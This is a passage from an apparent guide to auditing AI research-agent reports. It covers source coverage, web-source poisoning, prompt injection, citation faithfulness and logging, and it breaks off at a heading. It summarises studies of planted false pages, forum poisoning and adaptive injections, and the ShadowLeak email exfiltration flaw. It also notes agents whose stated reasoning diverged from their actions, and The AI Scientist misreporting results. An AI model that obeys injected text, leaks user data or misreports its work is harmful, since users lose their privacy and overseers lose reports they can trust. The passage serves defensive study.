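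This method is called capture-recapture. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases a disease register has missed, and *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to literature searches. A study of Belgian disease reporting, *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, uses a slightly different version known as Chapman's formula:

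total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each search, and *m* is the number found by both. The formula gives 49.8 for the example. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could be as high as about 55 by chance.

With more than two searches, the estimated number of missing articles also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

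The most important assumption is that the two searches are independent, meaning that a source found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Two runs of one agent break it because they use the same model and search index, and both tend to find prominent sources. The second run therefore finds more of the same sources than an independent search would, which makes the first look more complete than it is and the estimated total too low.

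Liu and colleagues' results show roughly how large this error is, because the Cochrane lists give a total for comparison. The researchers ran each prompt four times and used the Jaccard index to measure how similar the runs were. The index is the number of studies that two runs share divided by the number that either found. It averaged 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. The table uses these averages to estimate what a reader would infer from two runs for every 100 studies on the Cochrane list.

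| Chatbot | Found by one run | Found by two runs together | Estimated total | Cochrane total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63 | 70 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude | 37 | 46 | 49 | 100 |
| Gemini | 17 | 22 | 24 | 100 |

Someone who ran Gemini's chatbot twice would have 22 studies and an estimated total of 24, and might conclude that almost nothing was missing.

Using two companies' products reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Across all their responses, Claude cited 236 of the 442 studies and ChatGPT cited 303, with 212 in common. That gives an estimate of 236 × 303/212, or 337, which is still 105 too low. Both favour large trials, so they tend to miss the same small ones. The landlord should therefore treat such an estimate as a minimum, which can show that a lot is missing but not that little is.

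### When to repeat a run

Some agents repeat themselves less closely than these chatbots did. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day in April 2026. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but the median Jaccard index between two runs was just over 0.01, so two reports typically shared only one or two addresses. Capture-recapture would estimate several thousand addresses in total.

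The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues counted particular studies on a closed list, while many interchangeable pages can answer an open question about cybersecurity. Two runs can therefore cite different pages for the same fact. The Google reports overlapped more in the organisations, products and other names they mentioned, with a median index of 0.12. Matching page addresses can make the estimate far too high, so anyone comparing runs should match the underlying studies or programmes instead. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one prompt on one product, and other questions may give quite different figures.

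Repeating a run is informative when the results differ on something that matters. If one run recommends heat pumps and the next advises against them, the answer depends on which sources the agent happened to read, and the landlord shouldn't rely on either report until she knows why they disagree. If the second run finds another rebate programme, the first was incomplete. In Pykälä and Kaski's experiment, the tenth report still added new names in every category except countries and hacker groups, which have fewer names to find.

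Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, since both may have missed the same source. Changing the product or the wording is usually a better test than repeating the same prompt. Twelve Claude responses to each question together found 53 per cent of the Cochrane studies, and adding ChatGPT's responses raised this to 74 per cent. Liu and colleagues also found more studies when the prompt came from a researcher instead of a patient. But 114 of the 442 studies appeared in none of the 720 responses, and a reader would probably have to search a medical database to find them.

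## Checking for planted and manipulated sources

Suppose the landlord's report names an installer, Delta Comfort, as the cheapest choice for rented houses, and cites a comparison site, a news item and a forum thread. The claim passes the citation check because all three pages exist and support it, but Delta Comfort may have written all of them.

A page can mislead an agent in three ways. It can contain a false claim planted for AI systems to find. Its owner can write it so that agents will select and cite it, which is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Such a page may be entirely true. Or it can contain a prompt injection, text that the agent treats as an instruction.

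| Problem | Stage it affects | Trace in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Planted false content | Retrieval and synthesis | Usually a citation that supports the sentence |
| Page optimised for selection | Search and choice of sources | A citation, but no sign of the pages it displaced |
| Prompt injection | Whatever the agent does next | Possibly none |

Commercial research agents are hard to test with planted sources because putting false pages on the live web could mislead real users. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that followed planted content all the way through a commercial research product. Most of the evidence therefore comes from chatbots, open-source agents and simulated search results.

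### False pages on the live web

A data void is a search term with little reliable material about it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids around harmless made-up claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. They published one page on each claim, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

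The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of the answers. The chatbots cited it in 28.6 per cent of all answers, used its content without a citation in 1.0 per cent, and only listed the link in 1.4 per cent. They attached a warning to 26.8 per cent of the content they cited or used, so about 22 per cent of all answers passed on the page's content without a warning.

Most of the difference came from where the page was hosted. Guerra and colleagues put 20 pages on an established site and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and these 41 pages appeared in 42.3 per cent of answers. Those appearances account for nearly all the successes, so the other 15 pages, on new sites that search engines had to discover, must have appeared very rarely. Skeptical questions helped only slightly, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference.

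The questions all contained the invented terms or claims, so few other pages competed with the planted ones. A general question about heat-pump rebates would return many genuine pages. The landlord is more exposed if she asks about an unfamiliar product name from an advertisement, because the seller may have written every page about it. Guerra and colleagues cite research by Alyukov and colleagues that gives a similar explanation for a real case, in which Kremlin-linked websites appeared in chatbots' answers.

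### Whether a research agent believes a false page

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a false document is among an agent's search results. They ran 100 research tasks on two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just mentioned or rebutted it.

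With one planted document, 54.7 per cent of reports reached the false conclusion, compared with none without it. Adding more planted documents or changing the document's rank in the search results made little difference. Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when they saw the document at the start, and in 85.5 per cent when they saw it just before writing. Agents that saw it early probably had a chance to find contrary evidence as they continued their research.

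The researchers couldn't change Gemini Deep Research's search results, so they supplied the documents as files while it searched the web normally. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports when given one document and 54 per cent when given three. An agent may trust a file from its user more than a web page, so these rates don't show how often a page planted on the web would succeed.

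Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, each checking separately, all recognised as false. The five included all three models that powered the open-source agents, so the same model could reject a document when asked to verify it and still rely on it while writing a report. This is a good reason to check a doubtful page in a separate session instead of asking the agent whether its report is sound.

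Some models resist planted sources much better than others. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. The table shows how often five of the models recommended the promoted product or service.

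| Model | One official-looking source | Three agreeing sources | Three sources citing one another | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |

The last column also includes attacks with hidden text, which rarely worked.

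A good score may not carry over to other questions. In a smaller test about add-ons for the AI assistant OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but even without planted pages it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases.

### Small edits to pages that agents already use

An attacker can sometimes plant text on an existing website instead of creating a new one. Agents often consult the same Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and other pages that the public can edit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to one such page for each of 11 topics. Their software inserted the words as the agent received its search results, so the real pages never changed.

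| Agent | Runs that received the edited page | Reports naming the fictional product, all runs | Reports naming it, when the agent received the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. In the detailed results, those figures correspond to the last column of the table above. Across all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports named the product.

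The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and usually saw only a short search snippet, where 13 words stand out. The attack still worked when the researchers added a longer passage to the end of whole Reddit threads. The planted text then made up less than 4 per cent of what the agents retrieved, but when agents received it, 30 to 53 per cent of their reports named the product.

For commercial agents, Zhang and colleagues could only count citations. Sites with user-written content accounted for 12.1 per cent of Gemini's citations but 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's. Gemini therefore looks more exposed to planted content, although OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them.

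After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online forums about medical supplements reported similar attempts and changed their rules. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10 per cent of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

### Pages written to be selected

Guerra and colleagues also examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for questions that require a web search. Pages that used technical terms accurately had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.11 times the odds. Pages that cited other sources also had higher odds, while pages with polished prose had lower odds. These are correlations, and good pages often have the same features. But a seller can easily add a few numbers and references to a poor page, so these additions are weak evidence of quality.

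It is less clear that rewriting a page for AI systems works. *What Drives AI Citations?* cites a recent benchmark in which most such methods were useless or harmful, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked.

Luo and colleagues got a similar result in 3,520 simulated research runs, where optimised pages and prompt injections had almost no effect. Planting an invented criterion for comparing products worked better, making the attacker's product the top choice in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. In the landlord's case, an attacker might publish a few pages recommending a "tenant comfort index" for judging heat pumps, on which the attacker's brand scores best. The agent could then look up every brand's score and base its comparison on the index.

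The criterion used in this attack appears in the report, so the landlord can search for who else uses it. If she finds it only on pages that favour the same brand, she should redo the comparison without it.

### Why agreement among planted pages proves nothing

Agents tend to believe a claim that several sources repeat. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three planted pages that looked like separate sources, it recommended the product in 39, 55 and 77 per cent of cases. Repeating a single source made almost no difference, so the model evidently discounted obvious copies but couldn't recognise disguised ones.

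A single page can also make a claim look independently confirmed. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) included planted pages with apparent ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback, all from the same author as the claim.

Such agreement adds no evidence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an honest reviewer is three times as likely to call Delta Comfort the cheapest installer if that is true as if it is false. One such review multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and three independent reviews multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. But if Delta Comfort would publish its pages whether or not the claim was true, each page multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of them leaves the odds unchanged.

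### Checking who is behind a page

The landlord can't investigate the owners of all 60 cited pages. She can limit this check to the pages that support her decisive claims or any recommendation that a named company would profit from.

She first checks who publishes the page. A comparison site should name its owner and say whether it earns commission from the companies it ranks. On a forum or wiki, she checks who wrote the passage, because Reddit's popularity is no reason to trust a comment praising Delta Comfort from an account that has never discussed anything else.

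Next she finds out when the page appeared. The Wayback Machine may show its earliest saved copy, and a domain registry shows when someone registered the address. A three-week-old review site is suspicious if it claims years of experience. An old address is weaker evidence of honesty, since Guerra and colleagues put 20 of their false pages on a site more than six years old. For a forum thread or a Wikipedia article, she needs the date of the comment or edit, not of the page.

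She then looks for agreement from a source the company couldn't have written, such as the state's contractor licensing records or quotes from competing installers. If three pages praise the company but the licensing board has no record of it, the praise shouldn't reassure her.

Finally, she checks whether the pages share an origin. She can compare their wording, dates and contact details, and search for any unusual phrase or figure. If all three pages report savings of "$2,847 per rental unit", they probably have one source. Following their links may not reveal a shared origin, because whoever planted the pages can leave the links out.

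A website can also show different text to AI agents and to people, a technique called cloaking. Luo and colleagues found no study of cloaking aimed at research agents, so nobody knows how common it is. If a cited page doesn't contain the claim, the agent may have invented it, the owner may have changed the page, or the site may have shown the agent a different version. The report alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, but a saved copy of what the agent received could help.

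### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injections already exist on ordinary websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Luo et al., 2026) searched for them in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and in two other sources. It reports that most of those it found are invisible to human readers, so opening the cited page is a poor way to detect them.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, hidden instructions to recommend a product worked in 0.3 per cent of cases on average. Gemini 3 Flash followed them 2.3 per cent of the time, but it recommended the product 18.2 per cent of the time when the same hidden parts of the page contained false facts instead. Models seem to have learned to reject hidden instructions more reliably than false facts.

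Low attack success rates can be misleading if the test uses only fixed texts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, and the original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of them. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text in response to the agent. Success rose to 30.66 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 78.81 to 95.41 per cent against the other five.

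An attacker who publishes a single page doesn't get 64 tries at a particular reader, though they could practise first using their own account. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded more often than those that had to make it take an action (81.43 per cent compared with 28.52 per cent for GPT-5.5). Research reports are mostly exposed to the first kind.

### When the agent can also read private files

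Suppose the landlord connects her email so that the agent can compare installers' quotes with prices on the web. The agent now reads her private messages and text written by strangers in the same run. If it follows an instruction in the strangers' text, it could send private details to an outside website, and the report might still look normal.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw found in ChatGPT's deep research in 2025. One specially written email could make the agent send data from a connected Gmail inbox to an attacker. The user didn't have to click anything and saw no sign of the leak. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network couldn't detect it.

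According to SecurityWeek, Radware notified OpenAI on 18 June, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Radware confirmed the attack no longer worked but said a fairly large threat surface remained. It had demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but the agent could also connect to services such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub.

This instruction came by email, but a web page can also contain one. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Rall and colleagues (2025) in which a malicious website made an agent with search tools retrieve sensitive company data and send it to the attacker.

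An agent's own searches can also leak private information, even without an attack. Luo and colleagues describe *MosaicLeaks*, a test with 1,001 research tasks that combined private company documents with the web. An observer who saw only the search queries could infer what the user was investigating and sometimes what the documents said. Agents that performed better tended to leak more, because they put more context into their queries.

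### How well the defences work

Developers can filter sources, tell the agent to verify what it reads, stop it from following instructions in web pages, or keep private data away from the web.

| Defence | What researchers tested | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to scrutinise sources | Three models, product recommendations | 17.4% to 31.4% | 6.1% to 24.6% |
| Prompt to verify evidence | DeerFlow with three models | 60% to 76% | 37% to 57% |
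| Second agent that checks the report | DeerFlow with three models | 60% to 76% | 20% to 58% |
| Both of the previous two | DeerFlow with three models | 60% to 76% | 15% to 62% |
| Filter for injected instructions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fixed attacks | Under 10% | 0.0% |

The first row comes from Chen and colleagues, the next three from Zhu and colleagues, and the last from *AutoDojo* (2026). For one of the DeerFlow models, the two defences worked less well together than either did alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results as the first, so it could find the false documents again and accept them.

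Blocking every site that users can edit would keep a research agent from reading comments planted there. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average number of sources per report fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking these sites also doesn't keep out false pages on other sites.

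Filtering by writing style looks even less promising. Some filters remove text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks are oddly worded. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the planted passages were more fluent than real users' comments, so such a filter would tend to remove the real comments.

Planted pages can also steer an agent's later searches. In *FORGE* (2026), Luo and colleagues study this attack and propose keeping follow-up queries close to the original question. They report that this cut the infection rate from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent, but they tested it on only ten questions. The restriction may also cause an agent to miss useful leads.

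Treating page text as data means the agent may use the information on a page but must not follow any instructions there. The filter in *AutoDojo* blocked every fixed attack, but with it the model completed 54.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5 per cent. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop Delta Comfort's pages, because they contain no instructions.

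Other systems restrict an agent to actions chosen before it reads any outside text. Luo and colleagues argue that this can protect actions such as sending a message, but not the direction of the research, because a research agent has to change its plans based on what it reads.

The landlord can keep her private files away from the web herself. She runs the web research with her email disconnected and saves the report. She then compares it with the installers' quotes in a new session that has no web access or other way to send data out. A planted claim could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't leak the quotes.

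## Making research tools keep a record that can be checked

The landlord found the ten-rebate limit by following links from installers' blogs to the programme's rules. She might have gone straight to the rules if a record of the agent's work had shown that they appeared in the search results but the agent never opened them.

### What the record should contain

A useful record lets the reader trace each claim back to its evidence. It must include the plan, the queries, the results the agent rejected and why, a saved, dated copy of each page it opened, the passage that supports each claim, and every step of each calculation.

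Several designs store parts of such a record. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping an address, an excerpt and a time for every source, and labelling each link between evidence and claim as, for example, support or contradiction. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores each finding with a verbatim quote, a summary, the page's address and the search task that produced it. No language model rewrites an entry after it is stored, but a model does copy out the original quote, so a program should confirm that the quote appears in the saved page.

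The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, require separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. A good source found later can change only the verdict on whether the claim is true.

Here is an invented entry for one claim in the heat-pump report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "After the rebate, a heat pump costs $11,000 per house." |
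| Task in the plan | Find the cost of a heat pump after rebates for a rented house in Sacramento |
| Query | "Sacramento heat pump rebate amount", 5 October, ten results |
| Results not opened | Programme rules (PDF), ranked fourth: "amount already found". Seven blogs: "duplicates" |
| Pages opened | Installer's rebate page, 10:42, copy saved. Installer's price list, 10:44, copy saved |
| Passages | "Customers receive $3,000 for each heat pump." "Typical installed price: $14,000." |
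| Calculation | $14,000 − $3,000 = $11,000 |
| Kind of claim | Inference from two passages, assuming that every house gets the rebate |
| Do the cited pages support it? | Yes, together |
| Is it true? | Not checked against the programme's rules |

The claim passes a citation check and the subtraction is correct. But the fourth row shows the landlord which document to open and the eighth which assumption to test, so she can find the limit of ten rebates in a few minutes.

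### Citing only pages that the agent opened

The simplest safeguard is to separate finding a page from reading it. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), the agent is instructed to find sources with search and to collect evidence it may cite with a separate "visit" tool. It may visit only addresses that an earlier search returned, and it must never cite a search result it hasn't visited, a failed visit or an identifier it made up.

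A model can fail to follow its instructions, so a program should also compare every citation in the draft with the log of successful visits and flag any that are missing from it. This check takes almost no computing and would stop an agent from citing an address it had pieced together from parts of real ones.

*MagTrace* (2026), a study of how language models collect findings on magnetic materials, measures how much searching improves citations. It scores citations on whether the papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. A model that wrote from memory scored 0.425 out of 1, a model given a single search scored 0.812, and the full agent scored 0.867, so most of the gain came from the first search. Among citations to real papers with abstracts, the abstract contradicted the claim 17 per cent of the time without search, 5 per cent with one search and 7 per cent with the full agent. The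 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a rule about opening pages.

### Choosing passages before writing

An agent that opens the right page can still write something the page doesn't support. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) has the model choose its evidence before it writes, which reverses the usual order.

The model first copies relevant passages, such as "up to $3,000 for each heat pump" and "no more than ten rebates per owner". A program looks for each passage in the source and drops any it can't find. The model then groups passages that belong in the same sentence and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes one sentence from each group. From the two passages above, it might write "The programme pays up to $3,000 for each heat pump, for at most ten per owner." The two passages become the sentence's citation.

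Slobodkin and colleagues compared this with ALCE, a method in which the model writes text and citations together and each citation points to a whole document. Both methods used Google's Gemini. For the human ratings below, they used a version of their method that plans and writes the sentences in one step.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Fluency, out of 5 | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Seconds to check |
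|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | ALCE | 87.6% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 59 |
| Answering questions | Passages first | 94.4% | 4.9 | 4.5 | 35 |
| Summarising several documents | ALCE | 89.3% | 4.7 | Not rated | 47 |
| Summarising several documents | Passages first | 79.9% | 4.9 | Not rated | 22 |

Checking time fell by 41 per cent for answers and 53 per cent for summaries, because the raters had far less text to read. The cited text for an answer averaged 48 tokens per sentence, compared with 2,153 for ALCE. The writing was as fluent as before, though the answers were slightly less helpful.

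Support improved for answers but got worse for summaries. A research report involves both answering questions and summarising, so these results don't settle whether the method would improve a report. About 42 per cent of the sentences that raters marked as unsupported were partly supported, and the missing detail was often elsewhere in the same source sentence or in the next one. The model still had access to the surrounding text and evidently used some of it, so a record should save the paragraph around each passage.

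*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) restricts the writing more tightly. The model writes a short program for each sentence, such as "merge sentence 2 with sentence 101, then compress the result", and separate steps carry it out. The source sentences used in the program automatically become the citation. The program also records how the model combined them, which would help in checking merged findings like PwC's investment and its percentage of fee income.

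The table compares this method with ALCE. Both run on GPT-4o and cite whole documents. The attribution score is an F1 that combines whether the citations fully support each sentence with whether each citation is accurate.

| Test | Attribution score, ALCE | Attribution score, programs | Answer quality, ALCE | Answer quality, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 62.7 | 87.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
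| Questions needing long answers | 55.4 | 94.4 | 39.4 | 32.3 |
| Summaries of several documents | 63.8 | 94.4 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

Every sentence had a citation, whereas ALCE left between 25 and 40 per cent of sentences without one. But quality fell on questions, especially those needing long answers. The measure of quality there, word overlap with a reference answer, is crude, and Wan and colleagues found a smaller loss with human raters. Shortening the documents first recovered most of the loss, raising the overlap to 38.4, but the attribution score fell to 87.7.

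Some research agents link evidence to whole sections. In *WebWeaver* (2025), a planner agent builds an outline in which each section cites items in a store of evidence. A writer agent then retrieves only the items cited for the section it is writing. This gives the model less material to mix up, but the reader still has to work out which passage supports which sentence.

### Interfaces that return the passage

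Software developers can also get cited passages directly from a model's interface. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Citations*, describes how one feature does this. The developer supplies documents and turns on citations. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model writes an answer with short pointers to the sentences it cites. The service then converts each pointer into the exact text and its location, given as a character range for plain text or a page range for a PDF.

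Because the service extracts the quote from the document, the model can't misquote it. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, meaning they lead to real places in the supplied documents, but a valid pointer can lead to a passage that doesn't support the sentence. If the model claims that landlords qualify for the rebate and points to the sentence about the rebate's amount, the pointer is valid but the citation is wrong. Anthropic also reports that the feature finds more of the right citations, and fewer wrong ones, than asking for citations in a prompt, but doesn't say by how much.

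The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs without extractable text. If a developer asks the model to extract particular values, such as a rebate and a deadline, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that each value will come with a citation, so the developer's program has to check. An answer in pure JSON, a common data format, may have few citations or none.

A developer could combine the feature with the safeguard on opened pages by having the agent save each page as plain text and supply the saved copies as documents. Each citation would then point to a passage in the saved copy, which the landlord could read even after the utility changed its website.

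### Whether the passage produced the sentence

When it launched the feature, Anthropic (2025) said that Claude could give references to the exact passages "it uses to generate responses". A returned passage doesn't prove that Claude used it. The model may have written the sentence from memory and then found a passage that matched, in which case the citation can be correct but isn't faithful.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, looked for unfaithful citations by asking the model Command R+ questions and giving it five documents for each. They then copied a few words from a cited statement to the end of a different document and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when that document was random, and in 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited. The second figure measures how often planted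 words led one model to cite a relevant document, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for ordinary citations, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and found much lower rates. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and planted four words at a time. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. The citation changed in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

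Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with what the model did when they planted nothing. Some passages already had a citation for another sentence, and without planting, the model cited those passages somewhere in its answer every time. After planting, it cited them 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so that high rate is not evidence that planting caused the citations.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful than the original, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. All the models received fixed passages and couldn't search, so the result applies only to how they cite, not to how they choose sources.

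Both experiments show that models sometimes choose a citation by matching words. They don't show where the answer came from, since a model could get the answer from the right passage and then cite the wrong one. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, if the model could have answered without the passage.

The landlord can run a rough test herself on a decisive claim. She changes $3,000 to $2,500 in the saved copy, gives it to the model as the only document and asks for the rebate amount again. If the model still answers $3,000, it isn't relying on that page. To decide whether the claim is true, it matters more whether the page supports the answer than whether the model got the answer from it. Where the answer came from matters when she wants to know whether the agent's answer would have reflected a change to the page.

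If a research tool selects passages before writing and works from them, the text it cites is more likely to be what produced the sentence. If it adds citations afterwards, it may not find the right source sentences. When Wan and colleagues asked a model to add sentence-level citations to finished answers, its choices barely overlapped with those of human annotators, with an F1 of 7.8. Reconstructing each sentence as a program raised the F1 to 47.4, although the precision and recall they report imply about 44.

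### A system log and the agent's own account

If the landlord asks the agent which pages it read, its answer is also generated text, which could include a page that failed to load or leave out a search that found nothing. A system log is better evidence because ordinary software writes it when the agent runs a search or opens a page.

Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study called *VERITAS*, in which the written reasoning of two search agents didn't always match the searches they ran, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. The agents were small, but the finding is a good reason to compare an agent's account of its work with its log.

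In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a tool that keeps such a log for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It records the start and end of each session and the moments before and after each tool call, and saves an unaltered copy of the transcript. It flags unfamiliar types of entries instead of silently dropping them. In one example, the agent's first analysis script crashed, and the record linked the crash to the repair and the successful second run.

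A language model then groups the entries and links each conclusion to the actions and files that support it. Kim and colleagues warn that these links are interpretations and may be wrong, so their tool keeps the original entries visible.

Even a perfect log doesn't show why the agent drew a conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues discuss an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. One of the system's papers claimed more efficient training, although the experiment had used more computing power. The logs showed which code had run, but reviewers needed hours to work out that the system had treated higher accuracy as efficiency.

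The record therefore needs both kinds of evidence, with each field labeled to show which kind it contains. In the heat-pump entry, the log can show that the agent never opened the rules, but the reason given, "amount already found", is only the model's account.

### Approving the work in stages

A reader can use these records during the research by approving the plan and then the sources before the agent writes anything.

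Many failures seem to begin with the plan. Rasheed and colleagues cite an analysis of about 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, in which 44.2 per cent of failures came from specification errors such as misreading the task. Those systems did many kinds of work, so the figure may not apply to research reports, but Li and colleagues also found that most uncorrected errors began when the agent broke the question into parts. Neither result shows that users notice a bad plan. For example, a plan about rebates for homeowners looks complete to the landlord until she compares it with her question, which asked about "rented houses".

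Approving sources early is useful because late corrections can damage a report. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* found that revised reports from OpenAI's agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations than the first drafts. When the Sonar agent revised its reports after reflecting on them, 68 per cent ended up with no citations. If the landlord notices that the programme's rules are missing from the source list, she can add them before the agent writes a draft.

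However, the agent may cite papers that aren't on the approved list. In half of the queries that *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* examined, the report cited more papers than the search had identified as relevant. The landlord should use a program to compare the final citations with the list she approved.

Next, the agent can deliver an evidence table, with one row for each important claim, before it writes any prose. Each row should give the source passage, any evidence against the claim and a label marking any inference or uncertainty. The instructions in *CompareDR* also include the label "insufficient material" for a page that wouldn't load, so it doesn't count as a contradiction.

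The evidence for this step is indirect, because neither of the relevant studies compared a table with a finished report. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that short passages save checking time, and the experts in *DeepFact* resisted most of a checker's bad advice after reaching their own verdicts. A table might help in the same way by letting readers judge each claim before they read it in a persuasive paragraph. The labels would still depend on a model's judgement.

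### Long logs that nobody reads

A run with hundreds of searches produces a log that few people will read. The students who left most of the references in a short answer unopened are unlikely to read 300 pages of tool calls. Kim and colleagues similarly object that plain logs leave the reviewer to work out which events matter to a conclusion, which takes longer as the session grows. Their tool is meant to solve this problem, but they demonstrate it on two examples and don't measure whether reviewers work faster or catch more errors.

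Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking a report must take far less effort than producing it. They propose measuring the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim, the share of claims that have a complete path to a source, the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. These figures would be useful, but the paper doesn't measure them on real products.

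The landlord can open only the log entries for her 12 decisive claims and leave the rest until something goes wrong. If she finds that the installer's page is out of date, she can search the record for every claim that relies on it. Programs can also check the full log for citations to pages the agent never opened or quotes that don't appear in the saved copies. For these uses, the record has to be searchable and link claims to sources, and a long PDF of the agent's activity may not meet those requirements.

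### What buyers can get in late 2026

ChatGPT and Google's developer agents still offer only part of such a record. Their listed features don't include rejected results or working notes. Anthropic's citation feature returns passages and works with all the company's active models, including Claude Opus 5.5. But the developer must supply the documents, and Anthropic lists the feature as unsupported in Managed Agents, its separate interface for agents. A company that wants the complete record will probably have to build some of the record-keeping itself.

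Access to a system's code doesn't solve this. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, most of which run experiments. The developers had released code for 83 per cent of them, but only 38 per cent came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

A buyer can test a vendor's promises during a demonstration. She picks a claim from a report the agent has just written and asks for its complete log entry, including the saved page and the results the agent passed over. She asks which fields the software logged and which the model wrote. She then gives the agent a web address that doesn't work, to see whether the log shows the failure and whether the report cites the page anyway.

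The contract should specify that the record comes with the report in a format other programs can read, so that a colleague who receives the file can check it without an account. It should also state how long the vendor keeps the saved pages, because the utility might reject the landlord's application months after the run, and by then the page the agent read may have changed.

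## Deciding whether a report may be used, and who answers for it

Even with a complete record of the agent's work, someone has to decide whether the report is good enough for its purpose and answer for it if it isn't. Deloitte and KPMG, two of the largest accounting and consulting firms, both published reports in 2025 in which outsiders found invented or misused sources. Neither firm has confirmed using a research agent, but agents make the same kinds of errors.

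### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

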